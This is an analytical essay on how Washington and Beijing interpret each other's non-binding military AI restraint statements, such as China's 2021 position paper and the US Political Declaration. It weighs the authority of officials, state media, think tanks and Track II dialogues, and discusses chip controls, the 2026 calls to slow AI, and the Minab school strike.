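# How Washington and Beijing interpret each other's AI restraint statements

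## The statements and the people who interpret them

The United States and China both publish statements about how they will limit or control artificial intelligence (AI), especially in their armed forces. Chinese diplomats have submitted statements to the United Nations, American officials have asked other governments to endorse theirs, and since 2024 the two presidents have made brief statements about AI after their meetings. None of them is a treaty. Officials and analysts in each capital study the other's statements, and many conclude that the rival wants influence and has little intention of limiting itself.

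Chinese and American analysts each suspect the other country's government of using statements about AI to gain influence. On 23 March, five weeks after a summit on military AI in The Hague, Zhu and Su (2023) discussed American officials' presentation there of the Pentagon's rules for "responsible AI". In *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a report for Tsinghua University in Beijing, they wrote that Washington was building up a "responsible AI" image and competing for international discourse power. Discourse power (*huayuquan*, 话语权) is the ability to set the terms, norms and agenda that others accept, though in everyday Chinese the word can simply mean having a say. After China published its own principles for governing AI later that year, Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for the American newsletter ChinaTalk, thought Beijing might be seeking influence as the spokesman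 of developing countries. Huang did not use the Chinese term, and also saw shared security concerns on which the West could work with China.

### The main texts

A restraint statement is a non-binding public statement in which a state says it will limit or control its use of AI, or use it responsibly. The definition excludes treaties and private assurances between officials. It covers texts of very different weight, from a paper for a UN conference to one sentence in a summary of a presidential meeting. Analysts already treat such promises as signals. In *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, Zhu (2021) wrote that senior Pentagon officials were signaling military restraint when they promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. Zhu doubted those signals because the US Air Force was putting AI into bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

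China's first statement on the subject dates from 13 December 2021, when its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted a position paper in Geneva to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Li described it as China's first proposal for regulating military AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2021). The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on all countries, especially major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI and to keep weapons under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time.

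The American counterpart is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched on 16 February 2023 at the first REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summit in The Hague. The first version had twelve practices and the final text has ten. Vice President Kamala Harris announced that November that 32 states had endorsed the final text, which Steene and Jenks (2023) print in full in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Among other things, the endorsing states undertake to have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, to test military AI throughout its life, and to have safeguards against unintended behavior, such as the ability to switch systems off.

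President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023. The text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is mostly about civilian technology. In it, Beijing asks that AI always remain under human control and that all countries have equal rights to develop it. In the only sentence on armed forces, Beijing asks for "a prudent and responsible attitude". The ministry published a follow-up, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), on 26 July 2025. Its thirteen points cover matters such as infrastructure, data, standards and help for poorer countries, but not military use.

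The leaders' statements are much shorter. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

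The wording of these texts determines who has promised what. China's 2021 paper is an appeal about what "countries need to" do, so it binds China only by implication, as one of those countries. The Political Declaration also uses "states should" for its ten measures, but it ends with a list of things the endorsing states "will" do, the first of which is to implement the measures. On paper, that is a firmer commitment, but it applies only to governments that endorse the text, while the Chinese appeal is addressed to every country and requires no signature.

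### Why they need interpreting

A state that ignores a restraint statement breaks no law. Steene and Jenks point out that the Political Declaration neither changes existing legal obligations nor adds new ones. Washington chose this non-binding form. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in an international law journal, reports that a clear majority of states at the UN talks on autonomous weapons wanted a binding instrument, and that the United States was among those opposed. A non-binding text leaves armed forces some flexibility and implies that existing law is adequate. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a group that campaigns for a treaty, called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". So American restraint statements also had critics with no stake in China's rivalry with the United States. Still,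 the legal form is poor evidence of intent, since a government may prefer a non-binding text whether or not it means to keep its word.

Outsiders also have little means of checking. One of the Declaration's measures is that military AI should be transparent, and auditable by each state's own "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks point out that this does not require anyone outside a state's defence establishment to be able to audit its systems. The endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but the text does not define "appropriate". China's 2021 paper has no provision for inspection either. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that neither the dialogue nor the incident channel of September 2026 comes with enforcement or verification, and argues against judging them as arms control.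 Lonergan prefers to treat them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps by which rivals make themselves less opaque to each other and so lower the risk of accidental escalation. By that standard, a statement can be useful even if nobody can verify it, as long as it leads to some exchange of information.

The rival is only one of the intended readers. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that Xi announced the initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The United Nations later circulated the text as a General Assembly document. Its passages against "exclusive groups" and "technological monopolies" are both a complaint about American policy and an offer to governments that fear being left out. The Political Declaration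 had a different first audience. *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called it a "unilateral statement" and advised the US government to widen it by working with its closest allies.

Both governments also write for people at home. The White House's summary of Xi's state visit in September 2026, *Fact Sheet* (2026), opens with "Delivering for Americans". When the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, Senior Colonel Wu Qian, spoke about military AI in November 2023, he told Chinese readers that the Global AI Governance Initiative had sounded a "strong Chinese voice" leading global AI governance. In the ministry's English version of the same answer, the initiative had "contributed China's wisdom". An American analyst who reads the Chinese version will find an openly stated ambition to lead. That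 ambition does not show that the answer's promise of human control is false, because a government can want both a rule and the credit for it.

### Who speaks, and with what authority

In China the foreign ministry is the usual source for the country's position on AI governance. It publishes the main texts and keeps them in force by citing them. In April 2025, for example, it still gave the 2021 paper as the country's position on military AI. The defence ministry speaks for the armed forces in public. Wu's answer in China's Ministry of National Defense's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023) stayed close to the diplomats' language. Asked about press reports that the two countries might agree to limit the unsupervised military use of AI, Wu neither confirmed nor denied them. He pointed to the Initiative and to China's papers at the UN, and said that weapons must always remain under human control. The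 defence ministry is not a Chinese Pentagon, though foreign readers can easily mistake it for one. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Communist Party, whose Central Military Commission commands it, so the ministry's statements are official but are not orders to the forces.

The PLA's newspapers and journals publish essays by officers and military scholars. These essays are good evidence of what people inside the institution think and are allowed to argue in public, but weak evidence of what the PLA has decided to do.

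State media need to be read with more care, because they often mix official text with commentary. Xinhua is the most useful of them as a record. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which it issued after the September summit, is the Chinese government's list of results. The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid under the party's main newspaper, quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson on the 2023 Initiative and then added its own praise for China's "cooperative and win-win approach". Only the spokesperson's words are the government's position. An opinion column in a state outlet shows only that the authorities tolerate the view it expresses. China Daily's *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021) described the position paper as part of an effort to "actively lead" international security governance, and in May 2026 a columnist in the state magazine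 Beijing Review (2026) urged the two countries to prohibit the integration of nuclear weapons with autonomous systems. That proposal goes further than the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, and it would be a mistake to report it as a Chinese offer.

Scholars are further from government, though in China rarely very far. Zhu and Su published their report through Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), whose founding chair is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who wrote *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. A state research fund supported the work. Yet Zhu Rongsheng was by then an outside expert invited by the centre, and Su Shi was an undergraduate at another university. Their report is a representative example of an argument that circulates among Chinese specialists, but no more than that. Three weeks earlier, another CISS scholar had co-written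 a more positive piece. *With AI, best choice is cooperation* (Sun and Zhao, 2023) called the outcome of the same Hague summit "a valuable consensus for security governance". Both pairs of writers can be sincere, because Sun and Zhao were discussing the summit's joint call to action, which both governments supported, while Zhu and Su were discussing the American delegation's presentation. Quoting only one of the pieces as "the Tsinghua view" would be misleading.

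In the United States the White House speaks for the president, and most of what the public knows about the leaders' exchanges comes from its readouts, which are published summaries of meetings between leaders or officials. Each government writes its own, and officials choose the contents carefully. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the nuclear pledge "will be reflected in the readout" and presented it as the first time the two countries had made such a statement. One side may leave out what the other includes. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the White House reported that Trump and Xi had confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea, but Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* found no such confirmation in the Chinese statements. A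 promise that appears in both readouts is therefore much better evidence of agreement than one that appears in a single readout. Even a cabinet member's remark in a television interview, such as Bessent's about Shenzhen, is weaker evidence than a single readout.

The State Department negotiates with other governments and runs the Political Declaration. The Pentagon issues the rules that American forces must follow, including Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. The directive is an order to the department's staff and carries more weight there than a declaration does, although the Pentagon can rewrite it. Pentagon staff also publish under their own names. Shawn Steene advises the department on autonomous weapons policy and helped develop the Declaration, so the commentary by Steene and Jenks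 is valuable evidence of what the drafters meant, but its stated purpose is to promote the text. Congress can bind the Pentagon through laws and budgets, but a member's speech or a committee's report does not commit the executive branch to anything.

American think tanks have no authority over policy, whatever their connections. CNA, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US Navy, covered China's position paper within days in *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021). The same issue noted that China had signed UN guidelines against mass surveillance but was not expected to end its own surveillance programme. Chinese readers could reasonably take this as a sign of how American specialists receive Chinese pledges, but not as Washington's reply. Governments seldom explain in public why they distrust a text, so papers like CNA's and Zhu and Su's are the most direct evidence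 of how each side interprets the other.

Some of these analysts also meet in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts, often including former officials, who do not speak for their governments. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run one on AI and national security since October 2019, and members of both delegations wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* together. Zhu reported in 2021 that participants with military and diplomatic experience had, to varying degrees, let slip a worry about a conflict that neither country intended. At that time the two governments had no dedicated official channel for military AI. The unofficial talks had reached their fourteenth round by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). Their *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* draws on the talks for its advice to the official dialogue that Trump and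 Xi had agreed to in May 2026.

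## The Chinese view that American declarations build blocs and lock in a lead

Many Chinese specialists believe that the United States drafts AI rules with its friends and then presents them to the world as universal. In their view, the rules tie allies more closely to Washington and leave American weapons programmes mostly unrestricted while those programmes are ahead. Zhu and Su made this argument at length in their March 2023 report for CISS, the Tsinghua centre. They wrote that while countries argue over how to govern autonomous weapons, developed countries use "soft rules" to build up their own advantages. According to Zhu and Su, these countries also use their dominant positions in international forums to form "small circles" (小圈子) that exclude China.

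### A Western "centre"

Zhu and Su chart the membership of three forums that deal with AI: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies; the G20 group of large economies; and the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of discussions in the G7. They place the G7 countries, Australia and India at the core of all three, although India is an OECD partner rather than a member. China and Russia appear only as participants in the G20's AI principles. Zhu and Su accept that having a core group makes agreement easier for the countries in it. But they object that this structure pushes everyone else's proposals to the margins, and that the United States is using its place in the core to divide AI governance into a democratic camp and an authoritarian one.

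Zhu and Su's first example is the AI principles that the OECD published in May 2019. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, welcomed them as the first time that America and like-minded democracies had committed to common principles reflecting their shared values. Zhu and Su judge that the final text largely follows the tone of the American AI Initiative, an executive order of the first Trump administration, and they note that the G20 then adopted it. On their account, American values reached the G20, which includes China, through the OECD, which does not. This is a reasonable description of the text's route but weaker evidence of exclusion, because China took part in the G20's version.

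Zhu and Su next discuss NATO, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) and the AI Partnership for Defense, through which the Pentagon works with friendly armed forces. Members of these security groupings coordinate on technical standards, chip supplies and interoperability, the ability of allied forces to use their systems together. Zhu and Su conclude that Washington is turning AI governance into a security matter and steering its allies into a contest over both arms and rules. Much of this coordination would happen even if no one wished to isolate China, since allies that expect to fight together need compatible systems.

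Still, Americans themselves have linked ethics to alliances. In *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a brief for a Georgetown University research centre, Stanley-Lockman described "responsible AI" as the Pentagon's framework for its own work and for collaboration with allies and partners. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official responsible for policy on emerging technology, said in 2023 that NATO's AI principles were very similar to the Pentagon's and that this was "not an accident". He attributed the similarity to common values, according to remarks published on the website of Joint Base San Antonio, an American military base, but a Chinese reader could accept that explanation and still see the shared principles as a sign of a bloc.

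The Global Partnership on AI fits the argument less well than Zhu and Su suggest. France and Canada proposed it, and White House officials at first resisted, saying that overcautious rules would hold back the technology and that the new body would duplicate the OECD's work. Cédric O, France's digital minister, tried to persuade Kratsios that the West needed some common rules to avoid following a Chinese model, such as using AI to control the population. Washington eventually joined. Zhu and Su infer that it feared losing its leadership of Western rule-making and saw a chance to misrepresent Chinese uses of AI, but they cite no evidence for those motives. By their own account, suspicion of China helped bring the group together, but it was France that used this suspicion to recruit a reluctant United States.

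### Rules on conduct before limits on weapons

Zhu and Su noticed a change at the Hague summit in what people wanted to regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the closing session that arms control had traditionally dealt with capabilities or technologies, but that recent discussions focused more on which behaviour is responsible. American delegates spoke in similar terms. Zhu and Su offer three possible reasons. Specialists have not defined the technology well enough to know what to limit. Technically strong states may want to secure their lead before they agree to limits on equipment. And a state that develops the language and technical apparatus of "responsible AI" early will be better placed to lead the writing of international norms.

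For example, a rule that armies must test their AI systems and train the operators adds little work for a state that already has test ranges and instructors, and that state can go on building whatever it likes. A ban on weapons that choose human targets by themselves would restrict the states closest to having them. A country in the lead therefore has a motive to propose the testing rule and delay the ban.

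Zhu and Su have some evidence that advanced states think this way. When the head of Amnesty International called for strict arms control at the summit, the Dutch general Onno Eichelsheim answered that the Netherlands would have to make the same choices as rivals who were speeding up. But Zhu and Su write only that strong states "may" (有可能) have this motive, and they do not choose between it and the other two explanations. Nakamitsu, who was not speaking for any technically strong state, also thought it was necessary to focus on behaviour.

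Two months earlier, CISS had published better evidence in *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* (Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su, 2023), a study of the coalitions at the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. It draws on states' papers, 21 interviews with delegates and notes from six meetings. In March 2022 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed a voluntary list of "good practices". A group of developing countries, which had thirteen members by that December, opposed them and wanted a binding treaty to prohibit such weapons. The two groups also disagreed about what "human control" requires.

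Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su trace the split largely to capacity. Countries with weak defence industries expect to fall further behind, so they have more reason to want a treaty that stops the leaders. They are also short of negotiators. Some sent one delegate or an intern, and some skipped discussions altogether. A delegation that small can hardly argue about how much human control is "appropriate" for each kind of weapon. But a ban is simple to defend, and campaign groups are glad to supply advisers. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su also cite great powers' history of testing weapons in other people's countries, from American, British and French nuclear tests in the Pacific to Russia's use of new weapons in Syria.

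All this supports the charge that flexible, voluntary rules suit the strong. Only the United States and its treaty allies sponsored the "good practices". But the paper divides countries by technical strength, and China is technically strong. The Philippines, an American treaty ally, was one of the thirteen. Near the end, the paper lists China's 2021 position paper next to NATO's AI strategy and a Pentagon strategy, as examples of major powers and military organisations using soft ethical rules to tighten oversight. If the paper is right, Washington prefers rules on conduct at least partly because it is strong, and would probably prefer them even if China were not a rival.

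### The "contrast" remark

Finally, Zhu and Su charge that Washington uses "responsible AI" to compete for discourse power. At the summit, Diane Staheli of the Pentagon's digital and AI office described six guidance documents on subjects ranging from research to legal responsibility. Horowitz said that the updated Directive 3000.09 would set norms for military conduct and show the United States to be a transparent world leader. Zhu and Su concluded that the Americans wanted to become the model of "responsible AI" and so gain prestige in rule-making. This conclusion needs little proof because Horowitz had said nearly the same thing.

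Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023), published just before the launch of the Political Declaration, reports that the announcement was intended to highlight a "contrast" between the American approach and what a senior American defence official called "the more opaque policies of countries like Russia and China". The official added that neither country had stated publicly what procedures it used to make sure its military AI worked safely. Zhu and Su quote this second remark and call it ideological stigmatisation. They argue that the United States wrote its rules sooner than other countries, allies included, because it had better technology, more management experience and more combat use, and that the official deliberately ignored this. Their argument is a fair warning against assuming that a country is reckless because it has not published its procedures,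 but it does not rebut the official, since Zhu and Su do not name any published Chinese procedures.

The American remark about a "contrast" is the strongest support for the Chinese view. Before any government could endorse the text, its sponsors were telling reporters how it would make China look. A Chinese diplomat who read the article had good reason to think that joining would help the sponsors draw a comparison meant to make China look bad. The officials also gave other aims in the same article, which they could have held while wanting to embarrass China. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke of building an international consensus and reducing the risk of inadvertent conflict. A State Department official wanted support from Asia and Latin America, "not just a NATO buy-in", and expected that many governments would wrongly dismiss the subject as great-power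 competition.

The United States answers the charge of bloc-building by saying that any state can join. "We invite all states to join us," Jenkins said in The Hague, according to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*. When Washington announced the endorsements that November, the Pentagon's policy chief, Sasha Baker, said that the Declaration "creates a community for all states" to exchange best practices. In a statement carried by the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force unit, she also said that it built on the Pentagon's own principles and policies. So the United States was asking others to accept measures similar to those it had already imposed on itself. Not all the endorsers were allies. Many were key American partners, according to Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, but they also included Singapore, which has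 no defence treaty with Washington. Militarily neutral Austria later agreed to help lead the group.

This refutes the claim that the Declaration is a closed club, but it does much less to answer the complaint about who writes the rules. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) describes a conference at which more than 150 representatives of 60 countries discussed how to carry out the Declaration. Four other governments shared the leadership, and Mallory Stewart, the State Department official who gave the opening speech, agreed that Americans had no monopoly on good ideas. Even so, the agenda "drew heavily on the Pentagon's approach". The innocent reason is that the Pentagon had been writing such policies for over a decade, and Stewart called its experience "invaluable". But that kind of experience also lets a country with a head start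 set the terms for everyone else. Every government that accepts American terms adds to American discourse power, so a long and varied list of endorsers fits the charge about discourse power quite well, even though it counts against the charge of bloc-building.

At the Hague summit, China recommended working through the United Nations, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. UN negotiations let a government help write the text from the start instead of mostly accepting what a declaration's sponsor offers. That is a respectable reason for China not to endorse a declaration. The analysts whose views Wang reports gave the less flattering explanation that China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in agreeing to limit its military options.

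### Early movers and latecomers

The claim that the rules protect a lead became sharper after the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, where neither China nor the United States signed the declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee. Jin wrote that China had doubts about vague principles such as "responsible use" and saw no mechanism to balance the technical advantages of states that had moved early. Jin argued that the framework could therefore entrench Western technological hegemony and restrict the autonomy and security of developing countries. Jin added that China was catching up quickly and needed room to develop and deploy its own systems.

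Li Chijiang, the head of the Chinese delegation, spoke in more general terms. According to the foreign ministry's readout, Li asked countries to give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage", to protect strategic balance, and to support the UN in building standards on a broad consensus. These requests are consistent with Jin's explanation, but Li did not give them as reasons for refusing to sign.

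A vague rule could favour the countries that are ahead. If a declaration leaves "responsible" undefined, someone has to define it later through examples, test methods and technical standards. States with working systems have the most examples to offer, so their existing procedures would tend to become the standard. Latecomers would then have to prove that their new systems met a standard based on other countries' systems. The argument depends on that later step, because until someone takes it, vague wording leaves latecomers as free as leaders. Nothing in the Political Declaration caps what a state may build.

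Jin's account also has an internal problem. Jin wrote that the Americans stayed out because international rules might erode their first-mover advantage, and that the Chinese stayed out because this framework might preserve it. Each government may have had the fear that Jin attributes to it, but one declaration could hardly have both eroded and preserved the American advantage. China's need for room for its own weapons is an ordinary military motive, the same one that Zhu and Su suspect in the technically strong states of the West.

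American policy on commercial AI models gives firmer support to the view that Washington is locking in a lead. Hu (2026), in *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？*, a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused Washington of keeping its best models from other countries in the name of "safety". On 12 June 2026, Hu wrote, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two models from the American company Anthropic and temporarily barred all foreign institutions and nationals from using them. At the end of the month, another American company, OpenAI, released its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners" whom the government had vetted. Hu concluded that the Americans were creating an artificial "technology gap" to keep their advantage and have first use of advanced tools.

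Hu has not shown that safety was a pretext, because officials who sincerely feared misuse might have imposed the same restrictions. But the restrictions were government decisions with immediate effects, which makes them better evidence than the wording of a voluntary declaration. The June ban also covered all foreigners, including allies. A government protecting a lead might well do that, but one trying to build a bloc would have a reason to exempt its allies.

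### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Chinese commentators applied the same reading to calls for slower development from the heads of American AI companies. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the leading laboratories must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed. None of the three could commit the United States to anything. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that, the day after the essay appeared, Trump played down calls for the government to slow AI, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

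Chinese readers could object to much of the essay. Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Amodei also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". Chen (2026), citing Reuters, writes in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that Amodei wanted the democracies to slow down only as much as they could while keeping the American companies' lead.

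Within a day, the Global Times published a Chinese-language commentary, which Beijing Daily reposted as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). The commentator granted that AI carried real dangers for all of humanity, but said that under Amodei's plan the United States would first take China by the throat (卡脖子) and widen the gap, and only then negotiate, with conditions, about slowing down together. It would do this through chip restrictions, a crackdown on "distillation" (training one model on the outputs of another) and protection against the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The commentator concluded that the true purpose was to contain China through technical barriers and a "monopoly on rules", and to shut it out of global AI governance. A Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts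 Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

The sequence is a hostile but recognisable summary of the essay. To Beijing, an offer to negotiate after the United States has increased its lead looks like an invitation to negotiate from weakness. The claim about shutting China out of governance is much less convincing, because Amodei thought a global slowdown would be impossible without China. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese observer of technology policy, made the stronger criticism. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Xiang acknowledged that Amodei saw an eventual need for cooperation, but objected that the same essay proposed measures to slow China down and openly sought a wider American lead.

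Others treated the companies and the government as one actor. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen whom Stan also cites, argued that once people describe an AI company's technology as deciding national security, the company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". That view may explain why Chinese analysts watch Anthropic so closely, but an executive's essay is still not American policy.

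In the Global Times report *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) cites experts who thought that the disagreement in Washington hardly mattered. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge over China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that officials like Johnson wanted to uphold American hegemony and that the companies wanted to stop competitors from catching up. In Ma's view, those who are ahead want everyone else to slow down when they find it harder to keep their lead.

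The motive is plausible, and an American who distrusted the companies might say the same. But if a call to slow down and a refusal to slow down both prove that the speaker wants to contain China, no American position could count against the theory, so it is useless as a test of intentions. The companies' conduct is better evidence. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) points out that the firms calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power, developing new models and preparing to sell shares to the public. An AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai responded more calmly to an earlier Anthropic proposal for a conditional pause. Its analysts explained that the pause would need verification and the participation of laboratories in several countries, which implied both the United States and China. But they also discussed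 the company's emphasis on safety under the heading "long-term positioning".

China's foreign ministry said less than the newspapers did. On 14 September its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day a reporter asked Guo to elaborate and to assess the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. Xinhua's Chinese report includes the question about weapons, but its English report mentions only "the risks posed by AI".

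Guo's second answer was milder. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo said that fast progress makes safeguards against loss of control more important, and mentioned a Chinese AI safety framework published the day before. Guo also said that AI governance needs "true multilateralism", with the UN as the main channel, because no single country or enterprise can produce effective solutions alone. This is the complaint about small circles in diplomatic language. Guo did not repeat the tabloid's talk of a Cold War plan. Xinhua did not report Guo saying in either answer whether China would consider slowing down.

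## The Chinese charge that American practice contradicts American words

Chinese officials and scholars also make the simpler complaint that American forces do not behave as Washington's declarations promise. This charge does not depend on the one about blocs, because whether American forces follow the Political Declaration is a separate question from whether Washington issued it sincerely or to gain influence.

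### Jiang Bin's warning

On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, about news reports that the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI, and that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang replied that such choices "erode ethical restraints and accountability in wars", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He objected to giving AI too much influence over decisions in war and giving algorithms "the power to determine life and death".

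Jiang also warned that the dystopia in *The Terminator*, a 1984 film in which AI-controlled robots fight humans, could one day come true, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. Xinhua's English report omits this warning, but Citizen Digital used it in its headline, *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world*. The same day, China Daily's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (Yang, 2026) cited experts who feared a global arms race and wanted clear red lines.

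The dispute behind the question was about who decides how the military may use a commercial model. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese study of American military AI, describes it in some detail. Anthropic refused to remove its limits on using its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon replied that a company's standards should not rule out lawful uses. In early March it labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which restricted use of the company's technology in military contracts. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their models on classified networks for "lawful operational use".

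"Unrestricted" overstates the Pentagon's demand, because the Pentagon wanted freedom from the vendors' restrictions but still accepted those in law. However, neither the Political Declaration nor Directive 3000.09 is law, so a company that agrees to every lawful use cannot hold the military to either. Google's contract reportedly states that its AI should not be used in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but it gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions.

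Part of Jiang's complaint has little to do with AI pledges. Jiang accused the United States of using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, and American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, reportedly with some help from Claude. A Chinese diplomat would have objected to that raid even if it had involved no AI. The Political Declaration does not commit the states that endorsed it to stay out of other countries.

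### Iran and the Minab school

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gave the critics more material. American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. According to Fudan University, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in May that Maven had supported strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. Stanley called this a success, saying the tools let people make better decisions faster.

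On the first day of the war, an explosion at a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 165 people, according to the Associated Press. Video showed what experts said was probably an American Tomahawk missile hitting a compound a few metres from the school. They thought the attackers were aiming at a Revolutionary Guard facility next door. An American official told the agency anonymously that the United States had "very likely" carried out the strike. No independent organisation could reach the site during the fighting.

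Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the number of children killed in the strike at about 120. The role of AI is still in dispute. Press reports citing American officials have blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

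Neither Xinhua's report of Jiang's answer nor the Fudan University analysts presented Minab as proof that American promises are worthless. Jiang spoke eleven days after the strike, but the report does not mention it. The Fudan analysts wrote in June that public evidence could not show that Maven or any particular model had caused the deaths, and they declined to blame AI. They used the case to illustrate more general dangers of fast targeting: databases go out of date, checks on the ground are inadequate, and secrecy makes it hard to tell who was responsible.

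That caution was justified, and the cause matters for the charge of hypocrisy. The Political Declaration calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking, but it does not promise that AI-assisted strikes will be free of error. If the Pentagon's findings confirm that staff relied too heavily on AI, the United States will have failed to do something it promised. If the cause was instead an old target list that no one had corrected, the error would be just as grave for the victims, but armies made such mistakes long before AI, and it would show little about whether the United States had kept to the Declaration.

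### Chip controls and talk of cooperation

The US Commerce Department first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, and again on 2 December 2024, sixteen days after Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. A Chinese official who followed this sequence could well conclude that Washington talked about shared dangers while doing what it could to hold China back.

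Two contributors to the June 2026 collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues at Tsinghua's CISS discuss these controls. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, wrote that American policy was moving from "innovation governance" to "strategic competition", and that officials increasingly justified export controls and investment limits on national security grounds. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University thought that Trump's orders of July 2025 combined new data centres with export controls to keep American technology a generation ahead. Neither accused Washington of lying about safety. Xiao worried that if both governments interpret every AI advance as a move in a zero-sum contest, cooperation on safety will become politically impossible when they most need it.

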